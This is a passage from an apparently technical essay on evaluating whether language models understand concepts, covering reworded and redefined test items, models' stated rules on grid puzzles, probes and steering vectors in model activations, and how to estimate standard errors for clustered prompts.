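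| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 92.2 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | MATH | 61.5 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 46.7 |

Irrelevant clauses made little difference except to Gemini on GSM8K, but they may have been too easy to ignore. The example that GPT-4 had to imitate mentions a discount on a pair of boots, then adds that "this information is incorrect and does not affect the actual price". A clause like that can't show whether a model uses every number it finds, because it marks the number as irrelevant. In a sunk cost question, a better clause would be "The company's main rival has spent $5 million on a similar product."

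Redefined terms caused the largest drops. The later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.2% of the original MATH problems and 96.7% of the GSM8K problems, but passed the redefined version of only 61.7% of the problems it had solved. Liu and colleagues conclude that models memorise knowledge rigidly and do not adapt it.

However, the scores for redefined terms may be too low. GPT-4 passed all three of CogMath's problem-solving tests, including the redefinition, on 87.0% of GSM8K problems, which is impossible if it passed the redefinition on only 79.2%. The study skips a test when GPT-4 can't write a suitable version of the problem in ten attempts, and the lower figure may include skipped problems as failures. If so, GPT-4 failed the redefined version of at most 13% of the problems. Some of those failures would be due to faulty questions or reference answers, since human checkers rejected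 about 5% of each.

The study's main claim, that ordinary tests overestimate models' abilities by 30 to 40%, is also weak evidence that models use shortcuts. The study counts a problem as mastered only if the model passes all nine tests, which GPT-4 did for 67.1% of GSM8K problems. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each test would pass all nine for only 63% of problems.

One of the nine tests removes a fact that the solver needs. If Ali has "some money" and Leila gives him half of hers, the problem has no numerical answer, so a model that replies "$71" is probably recalling the answer to the original problem. Another test scrambles the words within each clause and treats the result as unsolvable, although a person can easily work out "$21 Ali had". A model that still gives the right answer may therefore have unscrambled the question. GPT-3.5 passed the scrambling test on 66.6%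 of MATH problems and GPT-4 on 58.9%. GPT-3.5's higher score probably reflects the scoring, which counts any response except the original answer as a pass, including a failed attempt to solve the problem.

### Whether a changed rule is just harder

A redefinition also makes a problem harder, because the model has to read an extra sentence, remember the new rule and avoid using the usual one. Liu and colleagues assume that a person who grasps area would adapt to the new formula, but they did not test people. It is also doubtful that the test measures a grasp of area, since the new formula, four times the sum of a triangle's sides, gives a length.

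The versions with new numbers are a partial control, because they also require a new calculation. GPT-4 scored 13 points lower with redefined terms than with new numbers on GSM8K, but only two points lower on MATH. Skipped problems may account for part of either gap.

A better control is to check separately that the model has understood the new rule, as Wu and colleagues did. For the triangle, a tester could ask for the area under the new definition when the sides are 3, 4 and 5. The right answer is 48, whereas the ordinary area is 6. If the model answers 48 but goes back to the ordinary formula in a longer problem, it understood the new rule but didn't keep to it. If it can't answer the simple question, its failure on the longer problem is weak evidence of how it solves problems.

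The tester can also give the new formula an invented name, such as the "plim" of a triangle. The reading and arithmetic stay the same, but the name no longer conflicts with a formula the model already knows. If the model does well with "plim" and badly with "area", the usual area formula is interfering. If it does equally badly with both, the new problem is just harder than the original. CogMath reports only how often models passed, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

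Even clear interference would not show that the model lacks the ordinary concept. People used to driving on the left make mistakes when they first drive on the right, even though they understand both rules. A test for shortcuts needs items where the ordinary concept still applies, such as the product with $5 million in sales.

### Asking the model for its rule

A tester often doesn't know which shortcut to look for, but asking the model to state its rule may reveal one. Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) on the 480 test grids of ConceptARC. Each model had to return both the completed grid and the rule that produced it.

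The researchers compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind and sorted it into one of three groups. An *intended* rule uses the intended concept, an *unintended* rule fits the example grids but misses that concept, and a *wrong* rule doesn't fit the examples. Four people independently sorted 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 85% of the rules (a kappa of 0.70).

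In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from the grid. Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the "topmost and bottommost colored regions". Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the colours that appeared least often, sorted their digits and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right.

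The next table shows the percentage of correct grids that came with each kind of rule. The models could run Python code. In an earlier study, the people saw the puzzles as images.

| Solver | Format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
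| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| o3 | Images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0 |
| People | Images | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids in text came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. But for nearly 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was unclear or missing. If people used an unintended or wrong rule in all of those cases, their figure would rise to 26%, nearly matching o3's. If those cases resembled the rest, it would be about 9%. The lower figure is more plausible, but the data aren't enough to confirm it.

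The comparison also mixes formats, because people who see only images can't use the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given text might find some of the same shortcuts. But when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or wrong rule, so the text format does not fully explain its shortcuts. Python tools may, however, have let o3 turn the images back into numbers.

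Some unintended rules are closer to the concept than others. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell next to a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. This is close to a definition of "outside", although it would not erase the middle of a thick magenta object. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule works only when the covered shapes happen to be the sparse ones.

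Once a shortcut has been stated, a tester can write an item on which it gives the wrong answer. For Claude's stacking rule, that would be a stack in which the bottom shape is the most solid. Further test inputs can also help. Mondorf and colleagues gave each puzzle ten, partly to separate the underlying rule from incidental features such as colour.

### Accuracy can be too high or too low

Accuracy overstates a model's grasp of a concept when the model reaches right answers through shortcuts, and understates it when the model finds the right rule but applies it badly. Beger and colleagues found both problems. The table compares the percentage of all 480 grids that each model got right with the percentage for which it stated the intended rule, even if its grid was wrong. The rule figures for text combine the published results for correct and incorrect grids.

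| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, placed objects slightly wrong or confused colours. Such errors appeared in 49% of o3's classifiable responses and 77% of Gemini's. Scoring only the grids would make it look as if these models rarely found the concept.

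When the tasks were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often, although o3 got 21 percentage points more of the grids right. A small part of that gap comes from formatting, since Claude's accuracy rises to 59.2% if correct grids in the wrong format count. The rest arises because o3 succeeded more often with unintended rules and applied the intended ones more reliably. A tester who ranked the models by accuracy would conclude that o3 grasped the concepts much better than Claude, but the rules they stated do not support that conclusion.

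The size of the answer also affects accuracy. Puzzles about counting usually have small output grids, and o3 solved 80% of them in text, compared with 61% for people. Puzzles about cleaning up stray cells require the solver to copy most of a large grid, and o3 solved 47% of these, compared with 89% for people. But copying does not fully explain the difference, because about half of the models' rules that fitted the examples in the cleaning puzzles were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts.

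### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model could find an answer one way and then describe another. People do this too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explained their choices with plausible reasons that had not guided them.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule accurately described the grid that came with it. Excluding unclear rules and malformed grids, it did in 92 to 98% of cases with text and 94 to 97% with images. They conclude that the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles.

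This check can rule out a stated rule that contradicts the answer, but it can't distinguish between two rules that produce the same grid, as when removing the two smallest shapes gives the same result as removing the top and bottom ones. Cases where the rules produce different grids are more informative. In text, 52% of o3's incorrect grids came with an unintended rule. Since its grids almost always matched its stated rules, o3 probably reached most of these wrong answers by following the unintended rule.

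Models were also more likely to get the grid right when they stated the intended rule. The published percentages imply that o3 got the grid right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Such large differences would be surprising if the stated rules were unrelated to how the models worked. Puzzle difficulty may explain part of the differences, since a model may be more likely both to find the intended rule and to write out the grid correctly when a puzzle is simple.

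The rule a model states for a puzzle can change from run to run. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times in text form, a model's rules fell into the same group all three times for only 54 to 56% of the grids. Some of this variation may come from the people sorting the rules, but a tester who wants to know how a model handles a particular puzzle still needs several runs.

A tester can check a stated rule further by applying it to a new input where other plausible rules give different results, then asking the model to solve that input in a separate conversation. If the model's answer follows the rule, the rule predicts the model's behaviour beyond the case it originally described. More direct evidence of what produced the answer has to come from the model's internal activations.

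### Right explanations and successful actions

Chacón Sartori studied explanations in two technical tasks where measurements could show whether the stated cause was right. He calls an explanation *coherent* if its reasoning is internally consistent and *grounded* if the cause it gives matches the measured changes, so an explanation can be coherent without being grounded.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make ten small programs run faster by choosing among 12 compiler settings. It could see a few hardware measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast cache memory. In the other task, it adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier and could see direct measures of how training was going. At each step, it named a suspected cause and chose a change.

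| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning the classifier | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model recommended processing several values at once to reduce cache misses. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup probably had another cause. While tuning the classifier, the model correctly identified that a change in training method had made training unstable. It then limited the size of each update, but the classifier's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

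Chacón Sartori argues that the relation between explanation and success reverses depending on how much of the system the model can observe, but the evidence is weak. The tuning experiment had ten steps, so its percentages seem to represent six successful actions and nine matching explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. In a follow-up that varied how much history the model saw, average action success on the program task was 33% at best, far below the 72% in the main results.

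The measure of grounding can also be wrong. A measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason, or fail to change because the true effect appears elsewhere. The paper acknowledges both problems, and coarse hardware measurements make them more likely in the program task. The paper never measures coherence separately, because it assumes that the required output format guarantees it. The two tasks also differ in much more than how much the model can observe. The paper claims only that such a reversal is possible.

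The larger problem is that two overall rates can't show whether correct explanations go with successful actions. In the program task, the explanation and the action could both have been right in anywhere from 13% to 41% of steps. If the figure was 41%, every correct explanation came with a successful action, but if it was 13%, actions succeeded less often when the explanation was right than when it was wrong. Beger and colleagues' results are more useful here because they show how often each kind of rule came with a right answer.

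The individual cases do show that a model can succeed while giving a plausible explanation that doesn't account for its success, and that it can make a bad decision after a correct diagnosis. Chacón Sartori holds that understanding also requires the model to base its action on its explanation. An experimenter could test for this by giving the model a different diagnosis with the same measurements and seeing whether it chooses a different action. If its choice never changes, the explanation probably plays no part in the decision.

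## Looking for the concept in the model's internal activations

A model that correctly answers the sunk cost questions about the product and the patient in every wording may use a single rule for both or a separate rule for each. A model with a single rule is more likely to succeed in a third subject.

A model whose answers change may still have set the $8 million aside correctly and made its mistake later, when it added up the remaining costs or picked an option letter. Looking at the model's internal calculations can help tell these cases apart.

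Researchers have to run a model themselves to see its activations, so the results below come from open models. Most of these date from 2022 to 2025 and are weaker than the frontier models of late 2026.

### Activations, probes and similarity

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The layers also contain *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all.

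A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. To build one for sunk cost, a tester would record the activations for many questions, some with a sunk cost and some without. The tester would then fit a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. The weights of this linear probe define a *direction* in the space of possible activations.

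Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from the first group above a random one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates the groups, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information or that the information is about the concept. If every sunk cost question contains the word "spent" and no other question does, a probe can reach an AUC of 1 by detecting that word.

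*Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, needs no classifier. It checks whether prompts that share a concept produce more similar activations than prompts that don't. The usual measure for two lists of numbers *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal, or at right angles. This constructed table gives the similarities for two attention heads. The prompts ask for either the opposite of a word (its antonym) or its category, in open or multiple-choice form.

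| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | Yes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Category open, category multiple-choice | Yes | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open, category open | No | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | No | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open, category multiple-choice | No | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category open | No | 0.2 | 0.0 |

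A head's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and the "same concept" column, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Head 1 scores 0.84 because its two highest similarities belong to the pairs that share a concept. Head 2 scores 0 because it responds to the format.

### Heads that drive the answer and heads that track the concept

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used this score to search two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models for heads that respond to a concept in any format. They tested seven relations between words, including antonyms, categories, causes and effects, and plurals. Each prompt gave three or five solved examples, then a new word for which the model had to give the related word. The prompts were open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions in English.

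They also chose heads in a second way, by their effect on the answer. This method, *activation patching*, compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. The clean prompt's examples follow the concept (hot → cold, big → small). The corrupted prompt's examples don't (house → cold, eagle → small), so the model has little reason to complete "clean" with "dirty". The experimenters run the corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average output on clean prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer:

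effect = *P*(right answer, head replaced) − *P*(right answer, head unchanged).

A *function vector*, an idea from Todd and colleagues (2024), is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest average effects. A *concept vector* is the same sum taken over the heads with the highest similarity scores.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format. Vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept in open and multiple-choice form were nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors grouped by concept across formats but kept some trace of the format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models, measured this trace. Concept vectors for the same concept had a mean similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice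 prompts.

Part of this contrast comes from how the heads were chosen. Concept vectors are built from the heads whose outputs group best by concept, so they are bound to group by concept better than other heads do. The more informative findings are that such heads exist and that they differ from the heads with the largest effects. In all four models, the top five heads for grouping by concept and the top five for effect size did not overlap.

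The two lists overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads on each list had 28 in common, whereas two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten. A head that tracks the concept is therefore more likely than average to affect the answer, even though the leading heads on the two lists are different.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can also share important information. When Opiełka and colleagues moved a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open questions in English, the probability of the right answer rose by as much as 0.23, so the output must have carried some information that was useful in both formats. If two vectors of equal length share a component a fifth as long as the vectors themselves and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is only 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, but the shared component could still affect the answer.

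### Which vectors change the answer

If a model uses a representation, changing that representation should change the model's behaviour. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model processes a prompt. Each prompt mixed examples of two tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating English into French, and ended with a new word. The models tended to translate this word, and the researchers tried to steer them to the other task.

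The table shows the result for one word, "salty", in Llama 3.1 70B. Before steering, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and gave "sweet" 2%. Each cell shows the tokens whose probability rose most, with the increase in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
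| Open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector was slightly stronger when it came from prompts in the same format as the test. A function vector taken from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms such as *doux*, and one taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the bracket that opens an option letter. The concept vector pushed the model towards "sweet" each time. The researchers had used antonym prompts to choose the steering strength and the number of heads, so this example may make the method look better than it is. Across all the concepts and models, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the format.

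Another test shows that the antonym vector is not tied to English words. The prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. An antonym concept vector taken from English prompts then steered the model towards the Spanish antonym.

Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples. In the earlier study, Opiełka and colleagues found that the 70B model then succeeded 58% of the time with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors. For the 8B model, the rates were 50% with function vectors and 14% with concept vectors. Adding a concept vector seems to strengthen a concept that the prompt has already introduced, but not to introduce a new one.

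Steering shows that a vector can affect the answer, but not that it normally does. In patching experiments, none of the five heads with the largest effects was a concept-vector head, even when the clean and corrupted prompts had different formats. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads may be a backup that ordinary prompts don't need. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish these explanations, because a head will seem unimportant when it is replaced alone if several others do the same thing. It would be more informative to switch off all the concept-vector heads at once and test whether answers become less stable across formats.

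### Right concept, wrong answer

The 2025 study also compared concept vectors for right and wrong answers. The model answered 168 of 300 open prompts correctly and 132 incorrectly, and the vectors grouped by concept in both cases. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a model can represent the right concept and still give the wrong answer.

This success is limited. All the solved examples in an antonym prompt are antonyms, so the vector may only represent the type of task. A model can recognise that it should give an opposite without knowing the opposite of a particular word. Likewise, a model might recognise a sunk cost problem and still make the wrong decision. The scoring also accepted only one answer per word, so it would mark "little" wrong as the opposite of "big" if the key listed "small".

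For two other concepts, "previous" and "next", the study found mostly right answers but no shared representation. In one version of the task, the model had to continue a known list, for example by giving the day after Monday. In the other versions, it had to find the letter or word just before or after an asterisk in a row of symbols. Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of the list questions and 62% of the other questions right, but no head had a similarity score above 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the best head for the word relations.

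The maximum of this score is below 1 because the similarities take many values and the "same concept" column takes only two. If a share *p* of the pairs have the same concept, the maximum is about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.82 for the three word relations in this study and 0.87 for "previous" and "next". So the best head for the word relations scored close to its maximum, while the best head for "previous" and "next" scored far below its maximum.

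The researchers link this to poor performance on reordered alphabets. Llama 3.1 70B had to work out that if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" becomes "ghj". It solved 7 of 20 such problems with the normal alphabet, 2 of 20 when two letters had moved, and none of 20 when ten had. This fits the model having learned particular lists instead of a general idea of "next". But it failed most problems even with the normal alphabet, so something other than the missing concept must also have made them hard.

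A shared representation of "next" may also exist in a form that cosine similarity can't detect. It is debatable, though, whether the day after Monday and the letter after an asterisk are instances of one concept. The model must have learned the fixed order of the days in training, whereas the order of the symbols is given in the prompt.

### Truth in familiar and unfamiliar text

Probes can also show whether a model's information about facts survives rewording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").

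They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its *perplexity*. For a text of *N* tokens, this is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens)].

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had ten equally likely choices. Perplexity is only a stand-in for how rare such text is in the training data, but the two were closely related in OLMo, whose training data are public.

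For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on the original statements ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the datasets. It fell on all four datasets as the altered statements became less familiar. Changes to punctuation, typing errors and Yoda's word order lowered the AUC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, although perplexity hardly changed, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole decline.

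The size of the decline is less clear. Haller and colleagues measure it by the slope of a line relating AUC to perplexity, but for the same model, dataset and type of probe, they report −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. In the second analysis, the slope was −0.67 when they used only MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, so the representation got worse even for questions the model could answer. But the model had answered those questions in their original form, so the result does not show that its answers would stay correct while the representation got worse.

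The study also asked the model directly whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two replies. On a set of simple statements, this measure fell faster than the probes' scores, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes. The model's activations may therefore have kept some information about truth that no longer affected its answers.

The researchers left out ordinary rephrasings because they found it hard to automatically generate paraphrases that kept the meaning and were unusual enough. The changes they tested are therefore harsher than those in a good variant set. Heavy typing errors can make a statement hard for anyone to read, and machine translation can change its meaning, so a decline under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model represents a clear rewording of the $8 million question.

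### Whether the representation or the probe fails

A probe that works on original questions may fail on reworded ones because the model has lost the information, or because the probe learned a feature of the original wording and misses information that is still there. A tester can tell these cases apart by training a second probe on reworded questions.

| Trained on originals, tested on rewordings | Trained and tested on rewordings | Likely explanation |
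|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The same direction works for both wordings |
| Low AUC | High AUC | The information is present, but the first probe's direction doesn't capture it |
| Low AUC | Low AUC | The information is missing, or this kind of probe can't find it |

Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered text for this reason. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, had found that probes for truth failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. When Haller and colleagues trained non-linear probes on negated statements, the AUC was as high as on the originals. They conclude that the earlier probes caused the failure, not the model.

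That conclusion is right about whether the information is present, but the model may not represent truth the same way in both kinds of statement. It could have one direction for the truth of plain statements and another for the truth of negated ones. A new probe trained on each kind would then succeed, even though the model has no single representation of truth. Showing that the representation is shared requires a probe that is trained on some wordings and succeeds on others.

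A low AUC on altered text isn't conclusive either. Haller and colleagues used the activations at the last token of each statement. Rewriting a statement in Yoda's word order changes which word comes last, so the information may have been stronger at another token. Probing several positions would test this.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on original questions still works on rewordings. The study fine-tuned two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the two versions apart by their activations. On TruthfulQA questions, the probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model. On three kinds of rewording of 106 held-out questions, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing.

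The MMLU results count against Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends largely on the surface wording of the questions. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on MMLU questions for four of the five models, and 0.91 for the fifth. Those questions cover subjects such as chemistry and world history and differ far more from the training questions than a paraphrase does, so if surface wording were the problem, the probe should have failed on MMLU as well.

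A change in the models is at least as plausible an explanation for the drop in AUC as the rewording. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and warns that the paraphrase test may have used models fine-tuned with different settings. In another experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random data unrelated to right and wrong answers, and a probe could still tell the two models in each pair apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning itself changes the activations, so a direction from one pair of models may not fit another pair even if the questions are identical. Running the original wording of the 106 questions through the models used in the paraphrase test would show which explanation is right. If the AUC is also near 0.5 there, rewording did not cause the drop.

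Zolfaghari also tried to steer the models with this direction. The effects were small and irregular, and strong steering often produced repetitive nonsense, so Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the models use the direction.

A tester who trains a probe for a concept should keep all wordings of an item together, either in the training data or in the test data. Otherwise the probe can do well on a test item because it was trained on another wording of it. Zolfaghari found a similar problem when identical or nearly identical activations ended up in both the training and test data. For sunk cost, the training data also need cases where money has been spent but the question doesn't depend on it. Without them, the probe may learn to detect past spending rather than the concept.

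### Rewording the instruction

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different questions. One dataset has 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics. A model might process each story once with "What topic is this text about?" and again with "What emotion does this text express?". With the emotion question, the activations in the later layers grouped more by emotion.

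The researchers looked for a single rule that turns the activations for the first question into those for the second. They tried five kinds. The simplest adds the same vector to the activations for every story, and more complex ones also rotate, stretch or mix the numbers. Adding one vector explained the largest share of the change, but nearly reproducing the grouping by emotion or another requested property required a rule that mixes the numbers. The study covered three language models and three models that also process images, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

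When Cheng and Kriegeskorte reworded the second question, the fitted rules were "largely stable", so the models appear to have represented the request for an emotion in much the same way however it was worded. The rules carried over only partly to new sets of texts or images.

This is consistent with the results on truth, because the studies changed different things. Haller and colleagues altered the statement the model had to judge, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte altered the instruction and kept the story the same. Their rule also describes the average change over many stories, so, like accuracy, it can stay the same while individual cases change. A tester interested in variant sets would need to know how far the activations for each story moved when the question was reworded, and whether the answer changed with them.

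The same experiments show that similarity analysis can miss changes that affect a model's answers. Adding one vector to the activations for every story leaves the distances between stories unchanged, so an analysis based on distances cannot detect it. Yet when the researchers made only this change inside a model, its answers moved substantially towards those for the second question. Two wordings could therefore look identical in such an analysis and still lead to different answers.

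### What groups the grid puzzles

Similar activations can also reflect something other than the concept being tested. Mondorf and colleagues scored models on the 1,600 ConceptARC-100 puzzles and also examined how the models represent them. The activations formed clear groups, mainly by the operation a puzzle requires, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and much less by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". Puzzles about moving objects often fell into one group even when they belonged to different concepts and had quite different rules.

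Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models form stable abstractions of operations. The groups show that the activations reflect more than how a particular puzzle looks. The models could still have the concept of "inside", because grouping reveals only the largest differences between activations. A puzzle's operation determines what the model has to draw, so it may affect the activations more than the concept does.

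A tester could look for that smaller part by training a probe to recognise "inside and outside" puzzles in which objects change colour, then testing it on puzzles in which objects disappear. Each set would also need puzzles that use the same operation but involve other concepts. Success on the second set would show that the activations represent the concept separately from the operation. The tester could easily select suitable puzzles using the published records of their components.

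### Measuring answers and activations on the same questions

To find out whether a change in the activations explains a change in the answer, a tester has to measure both on the same variant sets. For sunk cost, the tester could measure, for each pair of wordings, how much the probability of "no" changes and how similar the activations are. Probabilities work better than single sampled answers, which can differ by chance.

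If the pairs with the largest changes in probability also have the least similar activations, the wording probably affects how the model represents the problem. A long rewording may change the probability and the activations for unrelated reasons, so the tester should compare pairs whose texts differ by about the same amount. If the activations are equally similar whether or not the answer changes, the cause probably lies in another layer or in a later step.

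Suppose the model answers "no" to the original question and "yes" to the rewording. The tester can then run the rewording again, replace the activations at one layer with those from the original, and check whether the answer returns to "no". The two questions have the same figures and the same right answer, so a return to "no" would show that at least part of the wording's effect is present at that layer. As a control, the tester should also insert activations from an unrelated question whose answer is "no". If those work just as well, the swap is transferring the answer "no" and not the concept of sunk cost.

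## Choosing the sample, estimating the error and reporting the result

Any score for accuracy or stability comes from a sample of questions. Suppose a tester picks 30 concepts, including sunk cost and base rates, and writes one item about each in business, medicine, law and engineering. With five wordings per item, that makes 30 × 4 × 5 = 600 prompts. The tester can then use the different wordings to score stability and tabulate the results by concept and domain.

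### Why 600 prompts are not 600 observations

Suppose the model gets 80% of the 600 prompts right. The *standard error* is the typical distance between this score and the score it would get on an unlimited number of similar prompts. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/600), or 1.6 percentage points. But a model that mishandles sunk cost will probably fail several of the 20 prompts about it, so the twentieth prompt adds much less information than the first.

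Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If each concept has *m* prompts, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the grades of two prompts about the same concept, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 20 prompts per concept and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 600 prompts then provide only about as much information as 90 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.2 points. The 95% interval widens from about 77–83% to 72–88%.

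The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a tester should check it in a pilot. At 0.1 the standard error would be 2.8 points, and at 0.5 it would be 5.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures from real benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, which makes it similar to a set of rewordings. Allowing for this grouping raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the same adjustment roughly tripled the standard error.

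Miller's method works directly from the scores, so it needs no assumed correlation. If *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score on prompt *i* about concept *c*, *s̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of prompts, it amounts to

standard error = (1/*n*) √[Σ꜀ (Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*))²].

The inner sum adds the deviations within one concept. Its square is large when the deviations mostly have the same sign and small when they cancel.

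### When to add concepts and when to add wordings

The correlation of 0.3 is an average over two kinds of prompt pairs. Each prompt has 19 others about the same concept, of which four are rewordings of the same item and 15 belong to items in other domains. Suppose the correlation is 0.675 for rewordings, which corresponds to a PVAP of 0.325, and 0.2 for different items. The table shows how the standard error of accuracy then changes with the plan.

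| Plan | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 concepts, 4 items each, 5 wordings | 600 | 4.2 points |
| 30 concepts, 4 items each, 10 wordings | 1,200 | 4.2 points |
| 30 concepts, 8 items each, 5 wordings | 1,200 | 3.8 points |
| 60 concepts, 4 items each, 5 wordings | 1,200 | 3.0 points |
| 75 concepts, 4 items each, 2 wordings | 600 | 2.8 points |

Doubling the number of wordings per item doubles the amount of testing but barely reduces the uncertainty, which comes mainly from which concepts happened to be in the sample. A tester who wants to know how well a model handles concepts in general should add concepts instead. Two wordings per item are enough to estimate average stability if there are many items.

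Extra wordings help a tester identify which items a model is unstable on, because a larger set is more likely to reveal conflicting grades.

A tester interested in a single concept needs more items about it. With four items in five wordings, the score for sunk cost alone has a standard error of about 15 points under the same assumptions. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 35 items.

Repeated runs barely reduce the standard error in this plan, but they are still necessary to separate the effect of wording from chance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this randomness, because that can change the score. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Its true average is 67%, but at temperature 0 it answers correctly whenever that probability exceeds one half, so it scores 75%.

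### Resampling by concept

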